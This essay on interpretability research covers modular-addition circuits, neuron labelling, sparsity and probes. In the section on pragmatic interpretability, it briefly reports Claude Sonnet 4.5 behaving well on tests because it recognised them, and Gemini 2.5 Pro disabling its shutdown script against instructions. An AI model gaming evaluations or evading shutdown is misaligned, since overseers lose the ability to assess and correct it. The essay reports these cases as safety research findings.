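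Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the danger using two sets, the concepts a machine uses (*C*M) and the concepts people understand (*C*H). Some concepts in *C*M may lie outside *C*H at first but become clear with effort or a good translation. Others, which they call alien concepts, might be impossible to translate. A few alien concepts would do no harm if little depended on them. If the model's behaviour depended heavily on them, even the weak principle would be false, and the field would face obstacles it could never overcome.

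They offer no argument that the principle is true, and invite others to prove or refute it. A mathematical proof that some networks must use untranslatable concepts would count against it. Experimental evidence is harder to judge, because researchers who fail to explain a component may have missed the right explanation, and explaining one component doesn't show that the others are intelligible.

Measuring what remains unexplained would be more informative. Gao describes a way to do this for features. The researcher writes an explanation of when a feature is active, uses it to predict the feature's activations, and replaces the real activations with the predicted ones while the model runs. If the explanation is good, the model should perform about as well as before. If researchers kept improving their explanations for years and these replacements still made the model much worse, the weak principle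 would be hard to believe. If the drop in performance shrank steadily, Hendrycks and Hiscott would have to explain why.

The claim that the project fails without the principle is right about complete explanations but probably too strong about everything else. Researchers can find and use a direction that changes a model's behaviour while much of the model remains unexplained.

### How a small transformer adds on a clock face

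The small transformer that learned modular addition contains an algorithm that people can follow from start to finish. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this single-layer network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. Much later in training it began to get the others right, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda and his colleagues then worked out how it did the sums.

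The network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. It stores each number *a* as two coordinates, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, where *p* is the size of the clock (113 for this network) and *k* is a whole number, the frequency, which sets how many times the position goes round the circle as *a* counts from 0 to *p*. The network then combines the coordinates of *a* and *b* according to two identities from school trigonometry:

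cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

These are the coordinates of the sum. The network doesn't need to subtract 113 when the total reaches 113 or more, because a position that goes past the top of the circle starts round again. Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct remainder.

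On an ordinary clock, with *p* = 12 and *k* = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 9 and 5, we start with their positions. 9 is at 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and 5 is at 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The first identity gives the cosine of the combined angle, 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The second gives its sine, (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The point with those coordinates is at 60 degrees, which is two o'clock.

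With one frequency, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the nearest wrong answers. Two o'clock scores 1, while one o'clock and three o'clock each score 0.87. On a clock with 113 hours, the nearest wrong answers would score more than 0.998. So the network uses several frequencies and adds their scores. In the small example we can add *k* = 5, which moves the position 150 degrees for each hour.

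| Possible answer to 9 + 5 | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 11 or 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The frequencies agree about the right answer and disagree about its neighbours, so the lead over the closest rival grows from 0.13 to 1.

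Nanda and his colleagues found these waves in the weights and activations. They then tested their account by removing frequencies, and the network's performance fell when they removed the main ones but not when they removed the others. Looking inside the network matters because a line of ordinary computer code would match its outputs without describing its mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a match in outputs "behavioural faithfulness". They want interpretability to aim for "explanatory faithfulness", which requires an account's intermediate steps to match the activations at each layer.

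### A second algorithm for the same sum

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can learn to do the same task in another way. They called the method above the Clock. In the other, the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the positions of the two numbers. For 9 and 5, this is halfway between (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5), at (−0.43, −0.25). The general formula for the midpoint is

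cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The part in the second pair of brackets depends only on the sum. On the 12-hour clock, every pair that adds up to two o'clock, such as 9 and 5, 12 and 2, or 11 and 3, has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7. The network can therefore determine the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks, because the part in front depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, where all the lines cross. On a clock with an odd number of hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. For those pairs, the network has to rely on other frequencies, which spread the numbers round the circle differently.

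A Pizza network's scores should therefore vary with the distance between the two numbers, while a Clock network's should not. Zhong and his colleagues used differences like this to tell the algorithms apart. They found that small changes in a network's design or starting weights could affect which one it learned, and that some networks ran several algorithms in parallel. Because both algorithms begin by placing numbers on a circle, a researcher who found only the circle might have named the wrong one.

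### What one small success proves

The modular addition result shows that at least one trained network contains a mechanism people can understand. The network has more than 200,000 weights, yet its algorithm takes a few lines to write down, so a network with many weights doesn't necessarily need a long explanation. Its Fourier method also shows that a network can use a concept that researchers didn't expect but can still understand.

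But the task suited the method unusually well. Unlike recognising a pedestrian, modular addition has an exact answer and well-known mathematics behind it. Hendrycks and Hiscott could also reply that a much simpler program can replace this network, as they predict for any model with a short explanation. And the Pizza algorithm means that explaining one network doesn't settle how the next one works, even on the same task. This counts against Olah's hope that the same circuits will recur across models.

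Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have tested how large a network they can fully understand. For *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, they trained very small networks on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. They think they more or less fully understand one with 32 weights, but they could not fully understand the next largest one they studied closely, which has 432.

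ARC's demanding standard requires an explanation to predict how often a network is right by reasoning from its weights, without trying it on examples. For a network with 10 weights that compares two numbers, the researchers divided the possible inputs into regions and worked out what the network does in each. They predicted about one mistake in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. They also counted how much they had to check in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights took 14 bits, four comparisons took 4, and confirming that certain pairs of numbers were almost equal took about 22, for a total of about 40. An explanation is complete if its total is no higher than the number of bits of selection training used to arrive at the model, and ARC thinks 40 is plausibly low enough.

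Checking one region at a time won't work for much deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In the network with 432 weights, ARC looked for features instead. Some neurons track the largest number so far, and others track the largest when one number is left out. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent for the trained one. But the handmade network has 22 hidden neurons and the trained one has 16. ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to anything in the handmade network, and 11 of the 16 are still largely unexplained.

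The two results are compatible because Nanda and his colleagues didn't have to meet this standard in their work on modular addition. ARC's result is still good evidence that complete understanding is a long way off. ARC's researchers believe that networks with a few hundred weights probably have to become easy to explain before the field can fully explain models with billions.

### Giving up on a complete account

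Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is a 2023 Google DeepMind project on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. The researchers worked intensively for months to find a group of components involved in one task, and the components did worse when the researchers slightly changed the questions' format.

Potts thinks this kind of judgement is unfair. For example, researchers who studied how transformers track word order found better ways to do it, which helped make it possible for models to read very long texts. He counts such work as interpretability in a broad sense, though Hendrycks and Hiscott might not. On safety he mostly agrees with the sceptics. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used circuits to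 find the cause or fix it. In August 2025 Potts felt he still could not point to a safety success.

Nanda no longer aims for complete explanations. When Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, he already saw interpretability as one safety tool among others. That December, he and his team at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had changed course partly because they were disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including their own. They also found that most existing methods struggled with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, complicated environments and long chains of reasoning.

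Their main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misconduct on the company's usual tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, because it had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers found a direction in its activations for awareness of being tested and subtracted it, the misconduct rate rose to about 8 per cent. This looks like the safety success that Potts was missing a few months earlier. It also fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's views fairly well, because the researchers used the direction without needing to know how the model computed it. One possible objection is that the direction might have included something related to misconduct, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team mentions this objection but doesn't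 think it applies here.

Sometimes the team studies a model without looking inside it. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a list of maths problems and notified that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying simple methods like this before complicated ones.

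The DeepMind team judges whether a method works by testing it on a proxy task, but warns that these tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a badly chosen test and still miss real deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that interpretability methods take more effort than methods that ignore the model's insides, and that if both are judged by the same measure, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The DeepMind team partly answers this by noting that a proxy task can test understanding directly. In one study they cite, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Even predicting what a particular intervention will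 do can serve as a proxy task.

### The case for aiming higher

Gao, an OpenAI researcher giving his own opinion, defended the ambitious aim in the same month. He compared pragmatic methods to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works again, without knowing when it will break next. Future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, so he thinks a safety method is more likely to keep working, or at least to fail with some warning, if people know why it worked.

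He also argues that ambitious research has a way to measure progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, and each head has 64 channels. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. They test a circuit by replacing each activation outside it with its average and checking that the circuit can still do the task.

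This comparison is less favourable than it sounds, because Gao's team trained new networks to have few connections. Their work shows that a network can be built to be easier to understand, but the networks in use today weren't trained that way. Gao acknowledges the difference and guesses that his methods could be extended to existing models. He also reports that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He takes this to mean there is plenty of room for improvement, but Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly take it as support for their own view.

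The two programmes are more alike than their names suggest. The DeepMind team wants ambitious reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among many, and its members disagree about how much effort open-ended research deserves. Gao admits that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible, but argues that the benefits would be large enough to justify trying. Neither post had been revised by mid-2026, although Nanda and Gao may have changed their minds without updating them.

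For now, Gao hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, the language model that OpenAI released in 2018. It has over 100 million weights, about three million times as many as the largest network that ARC more or less understands.

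## Does a neuron's label describe the neuron or the observer?

Explaining all of GPT-1 would require saying what its parts do. Neurons are the obvious parts to start with, because a network is already divided into them. But researchers have changed their minds about whether neurons can have trustworthy labels. The example they argue about most is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which is unit 55 in layer 4e.

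In 2020 Olah and colleagues reported that the neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to seemingly unrelated inputs. In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, announced that the same unaltered neuron detects V shapes.

### Five features in two neurons

Olah and colleagues explained polysemantic neurons by superposition, in which unrelated features share neurons because the network has more features than neurons. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. Suppose the concepts are poetry, dice, snow, bridges and owls. If each neuron represented one concept, the network could represent only two. But it can give each concept a direction and space the five directions 72 degrees apart around a circle. Unlike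 the neurons in the film classifier, these two can output negative numbers.

| Feature | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Dice | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Snow | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Bridges | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Owls | 0.31 | −0.95 |

A later layer reads a feature the way a researcher scores honesty, by multiplying the activations by the feature's two numbers and adding the products. If a text mentions only poetry, the activations are (1, 0). Poetry scores 1, dice and owls score 0.31, and snow and bridges score −0.81. A layer that ignores every score below 0.5 will detect only poetry, which is correct.

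Errors arise when two features occur together. A poem about snow produces the sum of the poetry and snow rows, (0.19, 0.59). Poetry and snow now score only 0.19 each, while dice score 0.62, so the later layer wrongly detects dice.

How often this happens depends on how rare the features are. If each of the five appears independently in one text out of a hundred, only about one text in a thousand contains two or more of them. If each appears in half of all texts, about four texts in five do. Superposition therefore works well only when features are rare. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that small artificial networks learn such arrangements when their features are rare enough.

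Someone who tries to label neuron B by collecting the texts that activate it most will find texts about dice and, somewhat lower down, texts about snow. No label connects the two, and there is nothing to discover about why they share a neuron, because the network would have worked equally well with snow and bridges swapped.

The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation about a neuron, from superposition, which is one explanation of it. For example, a network with two neurons and only two features might store poetry as (0.71, 0.71) and dice as (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron responds equally to both, so it is polysemantic, but the network has room for both features without superposition, and they never interfere with each other.

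If superposition is common in real networks, labelling neurons one at a time is a mistake, because the features lie in directions that no single neuron reveals. Many researchers drew that conclusion and began training sparse autoencoders to find the directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did this for a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14 on their interpretability rubric, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later used the same method to split some of that network's polysemantic neurons into more specific parts.

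### How the early labels failed

In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron's apparent meaning in a language model changes with the collection of text that researchers search. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list this among the reasons the field moved away from neurons. The same could happen with 4e:55. Someone who searched images of pets and street scenes would find cats and cars, but if they had searched images of flames and ships, they might never have thought of a cat.

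In 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to automatically label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. They showed GPT-4 passages on which a neuron was active and had it write a short explanation. A model then used the explanation to guess the neuron's activations on other passages, and the researchers compared the guesses with the real values. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent.

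This procedure has a great advantage over a person browsing images, because a bad label gets a bad score. But a label may score low because the neuron has no short description, because it has one that GPT-4 missed, or because the passages were a poor sample of what activates the neuron. For most of the next three years, researchers tended to attribute low scores to the neurons.

### Looking again at 4e:55

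Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026 and described it as an informal essay and a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion that people can read neural networks. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Goodfire was valued at $1.25 billion in February.

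Cammarata reinterpreted the neuron by looking again at a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times. According to the blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata wrote that he had never before asked what one thing the images might have in common. Once he did, he saw the V almost immediately. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it took him about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model.

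高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains why the older tools could have misled Cammarata. Feature visualisation can reach a high activation by taking shortcuts. InceptionV1 saw many cats and dogs in training, so whiskers and fur often appeared in the synthetic images whatever the neuron was for. Cammarata's team kept the visualisation program closer to how real photographs activate the neuron. They also looked at the images that suppress the neuron most, which a good label should also explain.

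The label "cats and cars" implies that a cat's face will activate the neuron whatever its shape, and that a jet of water won't. "V shapes" implies that a V-shaped jet will activate it, and that a cat's face will only if it is V-shaped. V-shaped flames and the spray from a fireboat do activate it, while balls and wheels suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a snail's shell or the face of a dobermann. "Cats and cars" doesn't explain the response to flames or pool tables.

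Still, "V shape" is a vague description. Someone has to decide whether the nose of a bullet train counts, and the cat legs in the 2020 description form a V in some photographs but not in others. Cammarata and his colleagues had the same difficulty with curves, and their methods would help here too. Researchers could draw Vs that don't belong to any object, vary the angle until the neuron stops responding, and have someone sort photographs without seeing the activations.

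Head Topics also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. This more modest claim is probably wise, because a neuron could respond to Vs in general and still respond more to a cat's face than to a bare V with the same outline. If so, both labels would be incomplete.

### The car among the dogs

Olah and colleagues had also presented, as evidence of superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah, who found the circuit in 2019, thought the network stored the car feature among unrelated neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that nothing in the later layers uses that combination. He thinks the "dog" neurons detect a pose that cars and dogs share, such as facing the camera squarely. He counts more than a hundred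 such pose neurons in InceptionV1.

His case is stronger here than with the V, because researchers can trace the weights and see whether any later neuron uses the combination. He knows of no other published circuit of the right shape, and many people do seem to have relied on one example. But the shortage doesn't refute superposition, especially since many researchers had stopped looking at neurons, and some have reported apparent cases in language models.

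Cammarata's experiments with network size are more direct evidence against superposition. If a network combines unrelated features in the same neuron when it runs out of neurons, smaller networks should do this more. He trained an improved version of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, and reports that neurons in the small networks represented broader categories rather than more mixtures of unrelated features. A small network might have a single neuron for all kinds of car, where a large one had separate neurons for particular kinds.

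The improvements were ordinary changes to the layout that help deep layers learn. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data, he now finds 99 to 100 per cent of neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He argues that the old design made the deep layers learn badly and that weak tools made them look worse than they were. The result is useful to anyone who can choose how to build a network but, like Gao's work with sparsely connected networks, it is less informative about existing ones.

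Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 also complicates the lesson that many readers took from the V. "Polysemanticity is often more a claim about the observer than the neuron", he writes in a passage that thezvi quotes. But he got readable neurons partly by changing the network. When he retrained the original design, its deep layers were still messy, even with his new tools. He says the least legible neurons he could find there had overgrown into neighbouring territory, which would be a fact about the neurons, not the observer.

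### What counts as one job?

Cammarata thinks most neurons in modern language models are readable too. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. They do not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. A neuron in a model like Qwen can activate strongly with either sign because it multiplies two weighted sums of its input, after passing one of them through a gate. The gate is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. If the sum entering the gate is 3 and the other sum is 2, the activation is about 5.7, and if the other sum is −2, it is about −5.7. If the sum entering the gate is −3, the activation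 stays close to zero whether the other sum is 2 or −2. So one neuron can have a strong positive response to one kind of text and a strong negative response to another, and Cammarata counts these separately.

His estimate depends heavily on his notion of an offshoot. He argues that neurons grow during training as branches do, a pattern he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", spread to "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In another illustration, a neuron for rapeseed flowers spreads to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli.

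Neel Nanda objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The broccoli example illustrates the problem because each step from flowers to broccoli makes sense, but enough sensible steps can connect almost any two things. Someone who knew only that the neuron had begun with rapeseed would not predict the dogs.

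Recursive generalisation can still be tested, because it predicts the order in which a neuron acquires its meanings. If a neuron grew by branching, researchers who save copies of the network during training should see it respond to "diy" before "do it yourself", and should find intermediate cases between distant meanings. Superposition gives no reason to expect either. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow and the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

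In one of his cases, the observer was at fault. He found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on strings of apparently random characters in web addresses and on some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found more "pr". This case is more convincing than the V because anyone can check whether a decoded string contains those two letters.

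### Why 1.7 per cent did not become 90 per cent

An anonymous OpenAI employee wrote that the essay might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history". Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Some of the excitement came from comparing the new estimate with OpenAI's 2023 figure, but the two differ in almost every respect, and thezvi, who otherwise admires the essay, warns that they aren't comparable.

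| | OpenAI's study, 2023 | Cammarata's audit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What was counted | Whole neurons | Poles |
| What it took to pass | A short explanation captures over half the variance in activation | The pole has one main job |
| Result | 1.7 per cent | About 90 per cent |

Counting poles gives a different result from counting neurons because each neuron has two poles. If 90 per cent of poles had one main job and the poles were independent, 81 per cent of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs might be unrelated.

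The pass mark matters more. Cammarata describes a neuron in Qwen that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose, using invented numbers, that out of 1,000 words it outputs 10 on two words about the Titanic, 2 on a hundred words about voyages and engines, and 0 on the rest. The label "the Titanic" correctly describes the two strongest activations, and most people would say that the neuron has one main function. But a simulator with that label would predict zero for the hundred weaker activations, so it would account for only about 28 per cent of the variation, measured by squared error. The same neuron could therefore pass in 2026 and fail by the standard of 2023.

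Cammarata concedes most of this. He says the percentage depends on the cut-off for weak activations and on what counts as one thing, such as whether the same idiom in two languages does. When he considers only strong activations in the smaller sets he has studied closely, he finds that about 97 per cent aren't arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think a single score is very important, and says he kept one because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number.

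A better comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL, both times. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata went back to it with modern AI tools and found one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons. Sampling error could shift that figure by about four percentage points, far less than the gap between 1.7 and 70 per cent. Either the tools have improved or the standard has been relaxed, and probably both. To tell how much each contributed, someone would have to score the new labels by the old test.

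Researchers have no agreed standard for deciding whether a unit has a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* finds several in use: the unit might fire on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, have a short description, play one causal role, or resist being split into smaller components. A unit can meet one standard and fail another. The history of the neuron for "iy" is arguably easier to summarize than what the neuron does.

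### Can a description predict the neuron?

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, relies less on anyone's sense of what belongs together. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, which studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The model's neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router sends each token, a word or a piece of one, to only a few groups.

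They first tested whether weak activations matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9 per cent. This gives some support to Cammarata's habit of judging neurons by their strong activations, since the model's predictions seem to depend mostly on them.

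However, an average rise in loss of 2.9 per cent could be spread thinly over the whole text, or it could come from one token in a hundred on which the loss nearly quadruples. Hendrycks and Hiscott would point out that the second possibility is the one that matters for safety.

Tigges and colleagues next asked how many different things a neuron does. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and how later neurons use its output, instead of comparing the texts that activate it, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

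Then they had AI agents, which can run experiments of their own, write a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a second model could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. How strongly this supports the description depends on how often the neuron fires in ordinary use. Suppose that it fires on one passage in 1,000, and that the description is right 95 per cent of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. The results for 100,000 passages would be as follows.

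| | Description predicts firing | Description predicts no firing |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires (100 passages) | 95 | 5 |
| Neuron does not fire (99,900 passages) | 4,995 | 94,905 |

The description predicts 5,090 firings, but only 95 of them (about 2 per cent) happen. The same description would look excellent in a test with equal numbers of firing and random passages, because there would be few chances for a false alarm.

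Goodfire's descriptions may be wrong less than 98 per cent of the time. A description can also score 95 per cent in a balanced test if it misses a tenth of the firings and gives a false alarm on only one silent passage in 1,000. In that case, about 47 per cent of its predicted firings would be correct. To tell these cases apart, we need the rate of false alarms on a large amount of ordinary text.

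Random text also makes the test easy, because it seldom contains near misses, such as a passage about another ship for the Titanic neuron. The old label for 4e:55, "cats and cars", might well have passed a similar test. If many of the images that activate the neuron show cats or cars, and most random photographs show neither, the label will separate the two groups fairly well. Only a test with round-faced cats and V-shaped flames would show that the label is wrong.

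Tigges and colleagues also ran two harder tests. In the first, they used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. A badly mistaken description probably wouldn't produce such text, but this test, like feature visualisation, shows only what activates a neuron most. In the second, they disabled neurons, which damages the model's predictions, and then filled in activations that a simulator had guessed from the descriptions. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. If disabling a neuron did ten units of damage and at most eight were repairable, the guessed activations would repair about 5.8. This result is the most informative because the simulator has to get the strength right at each token, and its errors are measured by their effect on the model's performance.

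### John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel

All these labels describe what makes a neuron fire. A label can also describe what the neuron does when it fires. A neuron in a transformer's hidden layer multiplies a list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. The list is the same whatever made the neuron fire.

Shone, of the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Dunlap, of Anthropic, published two posts on 23 November that start from this output. One of their examples is a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" in response to two prompts, one about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). Someone who read only the inputs would probably call the neuron polysemantic, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

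They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is strong independent support for the view that neurons are more orderly than they look, but their question was narrower than Cammarata's. A neuron that added one concept with its positive activations and an unrelated one with its negative activations would never add both at once. The label "adds John" also doesn't help anyone predict when the neuron will fire, so a full label would need to include both what the neuron adds and when it fires.

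They also addressed the worry that facts seem to be spread across many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong did usually require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model arrived at it.

### Millions of labels

Even if every neuron had a good label, there would be a great many to read. Goodfire's figure of 7.8 per cent came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) examined 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model needed to keep for each token when the loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed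 more of them.

| Family | Range of sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A person spending one minute per neuron, eight hours a day, would need about 600 working days to read those 286,000 neurons for a single token. AI agents would do most of the reading, though, and labels can be reused for later tokens. Cammarata's claim is about what each neuron means, not how many a model uses, so this count doesn't contradict it. The group plans to test his 90 per cent figure separately.

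The inneratom-ai group found two reasons to be careful with Goodfire's sparsity figure. First, Goodfire did not apply its rule to the shared expert, which processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons, the rule kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons, not 7.8. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12 per cent for the same rise in loss. Second, in two different mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective when the group examined only the tokens that the router had sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when the group sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model and says that its router may work differently.

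They also credit the research lab Transluce, which had shown a year earlier that circuits built from neurons could be small and faithful to the model. Cammarata's essay drew far more attention, but researchers had already begun returning to neurons before it.

Nanda's deeper objection is that labels leave out how neurons work together. In his deliberately silly example, as Hindustan Times reports it, a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The largest Gemma needs 286,000 neurons for one token. They form about 41 billion pairs, and nobody can check each pair for a meaning that neither neuron has alone.

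Cammarata expects neurons to become easier to label as labels accumulate. He compares a network to a crossword, in which every answer constrains the ones that cross it. He also raises the more ambitious possibility that reading neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls it highly speculative. According to IBTimes UK, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, responded to the essay with a parable and did not accept its conclusions. A map of labels would be much more persuasive if someone could use it to predict what a model was about to do when its earlier behaviour gave no clue.

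A label can be useful long before that. In their other post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by their labels and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Someone who has such examples and only wants to catch harmful text therefore has little reason to look for a neuron. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviour hidden in a model by further training.

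## What does a successful probe show?

A probe is a classifier trained on a network's activations. Researchers can train one for almost any property that people can label, and a high score can mean several different things.

### Training a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the truth of simple statements. They collect statements that they know to be true or false, run each one through the model, and record its activation at one layer. They usually take it at the last token, because by then a transformer can have combined information from the whole sentence. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, train their probes in a standard way. They subtract the average activation from each one, which leaves a list of numbers *h*, and compute a probability that the statement is true:

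*p* = σ(*w* · *h*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The weight vector *w* has one weight for each number in *h*. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results, as in scoring an activation for honesty. The function σ turns the total into a probability, so that a total of zero becomes 0.5 and a large positive total comes close to 1. Training changes only *w*, not the language model.

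Here is an invented example in which an activation has two numbers.

| Statement | Label | *h* | *p* at the start | *p* after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | True | (2, 1) | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| "Rome is in Italy" | True | (1, −1) | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| "Oslo is in Spain" | False | (−1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| "Cairo is in Peru" | False | (−2, −1) | 0.50 | 0.12 |

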